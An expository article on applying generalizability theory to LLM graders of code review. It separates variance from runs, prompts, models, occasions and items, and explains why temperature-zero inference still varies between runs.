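# Generalizability theory for LLM graders of code review: separating run, prompt, model and item variance

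## What are generalizability theory and code-review evaluation?

Generalizability theory is a statistical theory of measurement error. It grew out of educational testing, where the mark on a pupil's essay depends on the pupil, the essay topic, the examiner and the day. The theory provides a way to estimate how much each of these contributes to the spread in marks. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in full in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

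Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the main body of code. On platforms such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers comment on it. Language models now do part of this reviewing, and other language models grade the results. A language model that assigns a score or verdict is called a grader or an LLM judge. Its role is much like an examiner's, and its mark might change if the instructions were reworded, another model were used or the grading were repeated. Generalizability theory could separate these sources of variation if its assumptions, which its founders framed with people in mind, also hold for software.

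### One undivided error

In classical test theory, the older account of test scores, an observed score X is the sum of two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average a person would get over infinitely many equivalent tests. E is the random error in a single test. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance of the observed score X that comes from T. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

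Suppose a grader gives a code review 7 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Friday. In between, someone reworded the prompt and the provider replaced the model with a newer version. Friday's score also came from a fresh run. The review has not changed, so T is the same on both days and the two-point drop is a difference in E. The equation does not separate the effects of the prompt, the model and the run, but the remedy depends on which of them caused the drop. Averaging several runs reduces variation between runs, but if the new wording made the grader harsher, averaging more runs with that wording only gives a more precise estimate of the harsher score.

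*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab on measurement theory for AI systems, opens with a larger version of the same puzzle. A colleague re-runs an evaluation of ten language models, and the top two swap places. The second run used a slightly different prompt template, a different random seed and different annotators. If disagreement among the annotators caused the swap, adding test items would not help.

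Testers knew long ago that error has several causes, so they computed several kinds of reliability. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the American National Council on Measurement in Education, shows which sources of error each kind counts. Test-retest reliability compares the same test form on two days, so it counts variation between days but not the choice of questions. Parallel-forms reliability compares different forms on different days, so it counts both. Internal consistency comes from a single sitting and counts only the choice of questions. For the same test, parallel-forms reliability is almost always the lowest and internal consistency the highest. An engineer who reruns one prompt and reports the grader's "reliability" is giving a test-retest figure without saying that it excludes error from the prompt's wording.

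Generalizability theory replaces the single error term E of classical test theory with a sum, E₁ + E₂ + ..., that has one term for each source of error the investigator identifies. It separates these terms using analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher and others developed for experiments. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the groundwork to research between 1920 and 1955 and the core of the theory to technical reports of 1960 and 1961, which became three journal articles. The 1972 book followed, and Brennan (2001), in *Generalizability Theory*, gave the subject its extended modern treatment. Generalizability theory uses analysis of variance to estimate how large each source of variance is, whereas textbooks on experiments use it mostly to test whether an effect exists. The theory also adds terms that neither classical test theory nor analysis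 of variance had, and most of the thinking in an application goes into applying those terms.

### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as the pupils in a school test. In code-review evaluation, it may be the pull requests, when a team wants to know which changes are good, or the reviewers, when a team is choosing between reviewing tools. ("Reviewer" here means the system whose reviews are being evaluated, not the grader that marks them.) Mathematically, any source of variation in the data can serve as the object, and the investigator chooses which. The lecture notes *Generalizability Theory* credit Cardinet and colleagues (1976) with this principle of symmetry. The choice of object matters because variance between pull requests is the signal for the first team and a possible nuisance for the second.

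A facet is a source of variation in the measurement procedure. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) defines it as "a set of similar conditions of measurement". Prompt wordings are one facet, and each particular wording is a condition, or level, of that facet. Grader models can be another facet, and runs a third.

The investigator then specifies which conditions are acceptable, and all the observations that could be made under them form the universe of admissible observations. In Brennan's example, an investigator of writing ability will accept any of a large number of essay topics and raters. She might restrict the raters to college instructors with a doctorate in English, while a colleague might want high-school teachers. Both choices are acceptable, but results from one universe may be of little interest to someone who cares about the other. Similarly,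 someone studying an LLM grader might admit any faithful paraphrase of a marking rubric, or only the paraphrases that one company's engineers would write.

The universe of generalization is the set of conditions over which a particular decision is supposed to hold. It may be narrower than the universe of admissible observations. For example, a laboratory might study a grader under fifty prompt wordings, while a company might only ever use one of them.

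The universe score takes the place of the true score. Cronbach and his co-authors, quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981), describe it as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". Unlike the true score, it depends on the chosen universe of observations, and no universe's score has a special claim to be the right one. If a grader overrates long comments under every admissible wording, the universe score of a long comment includes that overrating. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

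Two facets are crossed if every level of one is combined with every level of the other, as when a grader scores forty pull requests under each of five prompts. A facet is nested if each of its levels occurs within only one level of another, as when each known bug belongs to a single pull request. In the usual notation, "×" means crossed and ":" means nested, so p × t means pull requests crossed with prompts and t:p means a separate set of prompts for each pull request. Crossing lets an investigator compare pull requests scored under the same prompts. Under t:p, low scores may be due to a poor pull request or harsh prompts, and an investigator cannot determine which from those scores alone.

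A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger set to which the investigator wants to generalize, and fixed if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest. The levels of a random facet must be exchangeable, meaning that another sample from the same set would have served as well, but they need not be drawn at random. Whether a facet is random or fixed depends on the claim the investigator wants to make. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang discuss a case in which two raters marked 419 pupils' texts on eight scales, including organization, vocabulary and spelling. The scale facet is fixed if those eight scales cover everything that counts as good school writing. But a specialist in second-language teaching would have chosen other scales, with more about grammar, so for a claim about writing in general the eight look more like a sample. The criteria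 in a code-review grader's rubric, such as correctness, clarity or usefulness, can likewise be fixed or random depending on the claim.

### The model for pull requests and prompts

Take the simplest useful design. A grader scores every pull request p once under every prompt t. Each score breaks down as

Xₚₜ = μ + νₚ + νₜ + νₚₜ

The grand mean μ is the average score over all pull requests and all admissible prompts. The pull-request effect νₚ is the universe score of pull request p, written μₚ, minus the grand mean. The prompt effect νₜ is the average score under prompt t, over all pull requests, minus the grand mean. It is negative for a harsh prompt and positive for a lenient one. The residual νₚₜ is what remains of the score after subtracting the other terms.

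In an invented example, the grand mean is 6, one pull request averages 7.5 over all prompts, and one prompt averages 5 over all pull requests. The model without its residual predicts a score of 6 + 1.5 − 1 = 6.5 for that pull request and prompt. If the grader gave 6, the residual is −0.5.

The residual mixes two things. One is a true interaction: this prompt may be hard on this pull request in particular, perhaps because the wording stresses tests and the change has none. The other is everything that would differ if the grader read the same input again. With one score per cell (a cell being one pairing of pull request and prompt) the two are inseparable, and Shavelson and Webb write the component with an extra letter, as "pi,e" for persons and items, to keep the fact in view. Repeating each cell pulls them apart. The model then gains a term for runs nested in cells:

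Xₚₜᵣ = μ + νₚ + νₜ + νₚₜ + νᵣ:ₚₜ

Only in a design with such repetition, and with every interaction in the model, does the last term measure run-to-run noise alone.

The effects are uncorrelated with one another by the way the model defines them and samples their levels, so their variances add. For the design with one score per cell:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(pt)

Each part is a variance component. The first, σ²(p), is the variance of the universe scores and therefore the signal. The second, σ²(t), is large if some prompts are much harsher than others on every pull request. The third, σ²(pt), is large if different prompts rank the pull requests differently, or if single scores are noisy. All three describe single scores. The model does not require the scores to follow a bell curve.

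A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components. A decision study, or D study, uses the estimates to calculate how precise a different design would be, such as one with more prompts or with nesting instead of crossing. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n, so if a team plans to average each pull request's scores over n prompts, σ²(t) and σ²(pt) each fall by that factor, while σ²(p) stays the same. A crossed G study is more useful than a nested one because an investigator can add its components together to predict a nested design, but cannot separate the components of a nested study to predict a crossed design.

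### Relative and absolute error

Generalizability theory defines one kind of error for ranking pull requests and another for comparing their scores with a fixed cutoff. If a prompt lowers every pull request's score by one point, the ranking stays the same, but a rule that merges every change scoring 7 or more now rejects some changes that deserved to pass.

Absolute error, Δ, is the difference between an object's observed average and its universe score. For n prompts crossed with pull requests its variance is

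σ²(Δ) = σ²(t)/n + σ²(pt)/n

Relative error, δ, is the same difference after subtracting from each score the mean of its group. The shift that all pull requests share drops out, and what remains is

σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/n

Each error has its own coefficient, a number between 0 and 1. The generalizability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(δ)]

and the dependability coefficient is

Φ = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(Δ)]

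Absolute error includes all of relative error and usually more, so Φ is at most Eρ². Eρ² is roughly the correlation to expect between two sets of scores if someone repeated the whole procedure with a new sample of prompts. In the crossed one-facet design, its usual estimate equals Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient familiar from psychology.

A team that ranks reviewing tools on the same pull requests, with the same prompts and graders, needs Eρ². The tools are then the object of measurement, and unusually hard pull requests lower all their scores alike. A team that requires a fixed minimum score before it adopts a tool or accepts a code change needs Φ. A team also needs Φ to compare this month's score with last month's if the prompt has changed, because the prompt's effect is no longer common to both scores. The same applies to ranking tools that were each tested with different prompts. Prompts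 are then nested within tools, so their effects don't cancel, and relative and absolute error are equal.

For a fixed threshold λ there is a more exact version of Φ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

The added term is the squared distance between the average score μ and the threshold λ. When the threshold is far from most scores, few decisions are close, and a noisy procedure can still sort most objects correctly. When λ equals μ, the term is zero and Φ(λ) equals Φ.

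Brennan's 1992 module works through these steps in a full example, in which persons write on several essay topics and raters mark every essay. Brennan calls the topics "prompts", but they are tasks for the writer, so their closest equivalent in code review is the pull request a reviewer is given. The table gives the components for one essay marked by one rater, then for the average over three topics and two raters.

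| Source of variance | One topic, one rater | Three topics, two raters | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 | 0.25 | none (universe scores) |
| Topics | 0.06 | 0.02 | absolute only |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 | absolute only |
| Persons × topics | 0.15 | 0.05 | relative and absolute |
| Persons × raters | 0.04 | 0.02 | relative and absolute |
| Topics × raters | 0.00 | 0.00 | absolute only |
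| Persons × topics × raters, with residual | 0.12 | 0.02 | relative and absolute |

Relative error variance is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, which gives Eρ² = 0.25/0.34 = 0.74. Absolute error variance is 0.12, which gives Φ = 0.25/0.37 = 0.68. With a pass mark half a point from the average, Φ(λ) would be 0.50/0.62, or 0.81.

The components also show that extra topics would help more than extra raters, because writers' relative scores vary far more from topic to topic (0.15) than from rater to rater (0.04). The Spearman–Brown formula, which classical theory uses to predict the effect of lengthening a test, gives a rise in the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85 if the number of topics is doubled. The components give 0.82. The formula's result is higher because it reduces all error, including disagreement between raters over particular writers, which adding topics doesn't reduce.

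Another investigator in the same example always uses the same three topics and so treats them as fixed. The persons × topics component then moves from the error into the universe score, because being good at these three topics is now part of what the test measures. Eρ² rises from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same essays and marks, but the claim is narrower, and the investigator can conclude nothing about how the same people would do on a fourth topic. At least one facet has to be random, because fixing every facet would make the error zero by definition.

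Nesting also changes the coefficient. If each topic has its own pair of raters, the procedure uses six raters instead of two, so their disagreements average out further and Eρ² is 0.76. Since the coefficient changes even though the variance components stay the same, readers can learn very little from one reported without its design and universe.

The coefficients also depend on how much the objects differ. If the relative error variance stays at 0.09 but the variance between persons drops from 0.25 to 0.05, Eρ² falls to 0.36, although the marking is no worse. Brennan's 2003 paper therefore advises readers to look at the error variances alongside the coefficients. The square roots of the error variances are standard errors in the units of the score. In the essay example, the standard error is 0.30 points for comparisons and 0.35 for absolute readings.

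### Two kinds of code-review evaluation

In one kind of code-review evaluation, a reviewer model comments on a pull request and a grader model then judges the comments. Each score depends on a review run, which is one execution of the reviewer on a pull request, and a grading run, which is one execution of the grader on a fixed input. If the reviewer runs again, it may write different comments, and the score may change even if the grader works correctly.

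*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a grader can work, "LLM Scoring" and "LLM-Hit-Judge". In scoring, the grader sees the code and the comment and rates the comment on qualities such as usefulness, relevance and clarity. In hit-judging, it compares the comment with a defect already on record and answers yes or no to whether the comment identified that defect. A reference issue is such a defect, or any other remark known in advance that a good review should raise.

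*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing models on programming tasks, uses GPT-4o to grade code-review comments. The model being tested sees one fragment of a code change and writes a comment. GPT-4o compares it with a human reviewer's comment and returns a whole number from 1 to 5, where 5 means the two are identical. The prompt tells GPT-4o to imitate ten gradings internally and output only the final grade. In a G study, this counts as one observation rather than ten, because the spread among the imagined gradings isn't recorded.

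Hit-judging needs a list of reference issues. For MCR-Bench, a collection of 2,269 pull-request histories, Zheng and colleagues had a language model extract the defects that human reviewers had raised. They ran the extraction three times and kept only the histories on which all three runs agreed. Developers then checked the remaining histories. Each defect has a card with its description, location, type and severity.

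An evaluation has to combine its verdicts on single defects into a score. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the common measures of precision, recall and F1. Precision is the fraction of the reviewer's findings that match real issues, recall is the fraction of real issues that the reviewer found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A weighted version of F1 gives critical findings a weight of 4, high-severity findings 2 and low-severity findings 0.5. These scores can change sharply when there are few reference issues. The median MCR-Bench history has two defects, so changing the verdict on one of them changes recall by 0.5.

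In the other kind of evaluation, a model scores the code change itself rather than a reviewer's comments on it. *Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review* (Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models this way on 70 Java commits (a commit is a saved set of changes). Each model received the same prompts five times, with the context cleared so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. In the notation above, commits are the object of measurement, models are a facet crossed with them, and the five runs are nested within each pairing of commit and model. This design can estimate the variance between runs but not the effect of rewording, because each prompt has only one wording. NCME's slides call this "the problem of one": when a facet has a single condition, its effects blend into the others and the error estimates are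 biased.

### Tokens and temperature

Klishevich and colleagues also set each model's temperature to zero. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. To write the next token, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token from them.

Temperature controls this draw. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) names the draw as the primary source of differences between repeated evaluations. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing the probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the leading candidates and a high one spreads it out. Because division by zero is impossible, software conventionally treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always take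 the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so identical logits give identical text, but the logits can differ slightly between two runs on the same input.

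## Why do scores change between runs at temperature zero?

The differences in the logits begin with rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the problem with numbers limited to three significant digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,250.

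Floating-point addition can lose digits to rounding, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A language model computes its logits through many long sums. Servers commonly use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives different totals in BF16 but the same total in FP32.

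### How other users' requests change the order

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition, and the usual explanation for why that order changes between runs is parallel hardware. A graphics processor, or GPU, splits its work among many cores. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the cores finish.

Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time, down to the last bit, even though many cores work on it at once. Kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, can combine partial sums in a fixed order. Computing a model's next logits typically involves no addition whose order depends on which core finishes first.

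The batch does change between runs. A server processes requests from different users together to make better use of the hardware. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that their result for one request can change with the batch size.

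Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the variation looks random. Servers that run on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this account on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

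When the company replaced the ordinary kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical. The GPU's cores were still working in parallel, so parallelism alone cannot have produced the 80 versions. The experiment used one model and one prompt, so it does not show how many versions a code-review grader would produce.

Besides varying the batch size, servers cut long prompts into chunks of varying size and keep intermediate results so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse them. A grader that starts every request with the same rubric could easily trigger this reuse. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's default mode, the logits matched exactly in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, 49 of 90 between chunk sizes and 3 of 14 between fresh and reused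 results.

### From a near-tie to a different score

Most of these differences are too small to matter. Under greedy decoding, the text changes only if the two most probable tokens are so close in probability that rounding can reverse their order. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have", while another run on the same question assigned 46.65% to "have" and 46.64% to "know". Greedy decoding therefore wrote "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second.

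Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the two texts can become increasingly different. If a grader begins its assessment of a review comment with "The comment correctly" in one run and "The comment partly" in another, it may go on to justify a 4 in the first run and a 3 in the second, even though the logits differed only slightly where the texts split.

Runs that produce different text can still end in the same score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first systematic measurements of how much both text and answers vary between runs. The study ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each at temperature zero on five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. One task was about humorous edits of band and film names. When GPT-4o was given a few worked examples first, no question in that task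 got identical text in all ten runs, but 95% of the questions got the same answer in all ten. On college mathematics, again no question got identical text in all ten runs, and only half got the same answer every time.

Atil and colleagues found that overall accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. They could not inspect the hosted systems, but when they ran a small Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual server optimizations, it gave identical results every time. This is consistent with the later explanation that batching causes the variation.

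In 2025, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, twelve configurations in all. For one reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. The competition has 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. These figures include differences between machines, so they do not measure how much scores would vary on one unchanged server.

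More recent measurements also show that the effect depends on the prompt. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a study of how models write code alongside tests, reports 50 runs per condition at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical outputs throughout the study's main Python experiments but produced 6 distinct outputs in 50 runs on a different prompt. Its score, the number of tests it preserved, stayed the same across those 50 runs.

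RNJ-1, a smaller model run on local software, gave the same output in 49 of 50 runs under one condition. Only the first run differed, with an output more than twice as long that preserved all 73 tests instead of 34. A team that ran the model only once would have recorded that output as its normal result.

### Which outputs are vulnerable

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities rather than finished texts. They ran four open-weight models on four types of GPU, with the test question batched with other, randomly chosen questions. They repeated each configuration 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

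The variation was large for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 and 1. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. The difference comes from softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, whose logits differ by d, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times that change. If d rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.991.

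At temperature zero, even a large change in a token's probability may not change the text. A token with a probability of 0.8 can lose several percentage points and still be the leading candidate, because all its rivals together have at most 0.2. The text is most likely to change where the top two candidates are almost equally probable. A yes-or-no grader is therefore most likely to change its verdict when the two answers have nearly the same probability.

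Fu and colleagues suggest that an investigator could estimate this vulnerability from the token probabilities of a single run. This would help find borderline verdicts without many repeated runs, provided the interface returns the probabilities. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which lists token probabilities as unsupported.

Longer outputs are also more likely to diverge between runs, because every token is another opportunity for the text to change. If each step had an independent chance q of a reversal, the chance of no reversals in n steps would be (1 − q)ⁿ. With an invented q of 1 in 2,000, an answer of 20 tokens would stay the same 99% of the time, and one of 2,000 tokens only 37% of the time. Real steps are neither independent nor equally risky, but Atil and colleagues did find that longer outputs agreed less between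 runs, in the chosen answers as well as in the wording.

A grader that outputs only a number, as GPT-4o does in TREAT, has very few steps at which it can diverge. A grader that reasons first can produce different reasoning on each run, even if the number may then follow almost inevitably from that reasoning. With some current models, users can't turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model's reasoning is always on and that a request to disable it returns an error.

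The evidence on batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. The results are hard to compare because Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and varied the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared runs on two and four GPUs.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, so they can't use the fastest method for some sizes. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42.

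Later that month SGLang, another open-source serving program, gained a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% in this mode. In sets of 50 trials with the same input, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced the same one.

In 2026 both programs offer such a mode to anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. Turning it on takes one launch option in SGLang and one environment variable in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors.

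Hosted services have a reason not to offer deterministic inference, because it can slow down requests that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one of the eleven requests a server was handling needed a deterministic answer. The server had to use slower kernels for the whole batch, and total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

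Newer designs try to make deterministic inference faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but pads the batches to control their shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) uses its own kernels and reports only about 1.8% more delay. These results come from different hardware, models and workloads, so they don't give a single estimate of how much determinism slows inference.

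Deterministic modes may also not be fully deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each. Three of the four configurations gave identical logits in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between chunk sizes. These comparisons required every logit to match exactly, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text. The researchers' own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but so far it works only on a single GPU.

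*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that results can differ between types of GPU even with batch-invariant kernels. More precise arithmetic reduces these differences. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of answers diverged somewhere across their twelve configurations in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. FP32 roughly doubled the memory and time.

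Making a grader fully deterministic does not remove near-ties between scores. If the grader assigns almost equal probability to 3 and 4, it will return the same score on every run, so run variance will be zero, but changing one word in the prompt may still switch the score.

### Changes behind a hosted interface

Users of a hosted model cannot be sure that temperature zero took effect. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that setting a temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error.

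*Wrong and More Confident*, a study in which models took a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, but that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, the setting causes no error and has no effect. An evaluation log could therefore record a temperature of zero for scores that came from ordinary random sampling. For such models, differences between runs come from random sampling as well as rounding. Whether a model accepts the setting can also depend on its reasoning level. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature at the reasoning level "none".

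Scores can also change because a router may send two identical requests to different companies, which may host the same open-weight model on different GPUs or in different number formats. Fu and colleagues also cite research on detecting providers that substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

A provider can change its service without changing the model's name. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from several existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. Text watermarks commonly work by shifting the choice between likely tokens, so such a change could affect borderline scores. Moving to a newer model can also change the default settings. A request that doesn't specify reasoning effort ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and runs at "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5. Teams sometimes have to move because providers retire old models. Anthropic, for example,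 scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026. After a retirement, a team can no longer rerun the old grader through that provider's interface to check whether a changed score came from the code review or from the new model.

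## Can repeated runs at temperature zero be treated as a random sample?

Generalizability theory can estimate the variance between runs only if the runs are a sample from some larger set of runs. At temperature zero the software makes no random draw, and runs differ because of other users' traffic and changes at the provider. They can still be treated as a random facet if the investigator decides which larger set of runs they should represent and schedules the calls accordingly.

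### What a random facet requires

Earlier treatments of reliability assumed that every condition of measurement produces the same variance and that every pair of conditions has the same correlation. In 1965 Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam needed only the much weaker assumption that the conditions are a random sample from the universe. Two sets of runs therefore have to be "randomly parallel" rather than "classically parallel", in the terms of NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025). One set may show more variance than the other without violating any assumption, as Shavelson and Webb point out for observed scores in general.

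*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires repeated calls to a language model to be exchangeable and the random effects to be independent with a mean of zero. To be treated as a random sample, runs at temperature zero must meet both requirements and also represent a population.

Repeated runs are a sample of all the calls a team could have made with the same input, model and settings. The state of the server at each call (its load, chunking and hardware) determines the output, so a sample of runs is a sample of server states. The runs can still be treated as a random sample if the server's state is unrelated to the quality of the review being graded. A traffic survey similarly samples moments of the day, although the traffic at each moment isn't random. When a server runs in a working deterministic mode, there is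 no run variance to estimate.

Runs are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Usually it doesn't, but the first call can differ from later ones. The only deviant output in RNJ-1's 50 runs came from the first, which would happen one time in 50 if position had no influence. One possible cause is that later calls reuse intermediate results that the first call had to compute. A team can check for this by comparing first calls with later ones across all pull requests. Discarding the first calls can be a mistake, because in ordinary use a grader scores each review once, so all its scores come from first calls and the reruns are the unrepresentative ones.

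Independence fails more easily. If a team sends five copies of a request at the same moment, the server may put them all in one batch, where they share a batch size and probably the order in which numbers are added. Their results will then agree more often than those of five calls made at unrelated times. A script that sends thousands of requests in a burst also creates its own server load, which may be unlike the load in the grader's daily use.

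Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much such dependence increases the variance of a mean. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites Kish's formula for it, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the errors of five simultaneous runs correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the five runs carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones.

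### Replicates and occasions

Repeated calls in the same cell under the same circumstances are replicates, and they can show how much a score would change a moment later. To estimate how much it would change next week, the investigator needs runs from different occasions, each a set of calls that share a date, a server load and a model version. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise assigns run-to-run drift to an occasion facet.

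The two have different places in the design. Replicates are nested in cells, because the third call on one pull request has nothing in common with the third call on another. Occasions are crossed with pull requests, because everything in Tuesday's wave was scored under Tuesday's conditions. With p for pull requests, o for occasions and r for replicates, the model is

Xₚₒᵣ = μ + νₚ + νₒ + νₚₒ + νᵣ:ₚₒ

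The occasion effect νₒ shifts every score in a wave by the same amount, for example after an unannounced update makes the grader harsher. The interaction νₚₒ is the wave's additional effect on a particular pull request, and the last term is the difference between replicates.

Most reruns are done in a single session, so they can't show how scores vary across occasions. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, analyzes the same problem for an essay test with only one topic, and the same algebra applies to a grader tested on only one occasion. The data cannot separate σ²(p) from σ²(po), so the usual formula counts both as signal.

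Suppose that σ²(p) is 0.6, σ²(po) is 0.2 and the replicate variance is 0.2. These figures are invented. From five calls per pull request in one wave, the analysis returns

(0.6 + 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2/5) = 0.95

If a claim is meant to hold for any week, σ²(po) is part of the error, and the coefficient for the same data is 0.6/0.84 = 0.71. If the team had made each of the five calls in a separate wave, the coefficient would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.88. The relative error variance is 0.24 with one wave and 0.08 with five. The design effect predicts this threefold difference, since errors within a wave correlate at 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

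More data of the same kind would not help. Brennan describes testing organizations that call their essay scoring highly reliable because many separate analyses, each using a different single topic, all give high correlations. Those correlations are all inflated in the same way. Similarly, ten teams that each rerun a grader for one afternoon could all report excellent consistency and be wrong about next month's scores. Brennan's solution is an auxiliary study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two levels of the hidden facet. For a grader, this could mean rescoring a subset of the pull requests on a few other days.

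The timing of the calls therefore depends on the claim. To measure replicate noise, a team should make the calls close together, on one model version and at a normal load, and shuffle their order so that copies of one request don't land in the same batch. To measure variation across occasions, it should score all the pull requests in several waves, at different hours and on different weekdays, with at least two calls per pull request in each wave. The second call lets the team separate νₚₒ from replicate noise. With one call per pull request in each wave, it can estimate only the sum of the two, which is enough if it will never make more than one call per wave in practice.

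Waves on one model version can represent other waves on that version, but a new version is not just another occasion. Versions are few, they arrive in order, and the provider chooses each one for a reason, so the last three are not a random sample from which to predict the next. Messing treats models as a fixed facet on similar grounds, because users select them deliberately. If the provider changes the version and both versions are available, a team can score the same pull requests under both and report the difference as a fixed shift.

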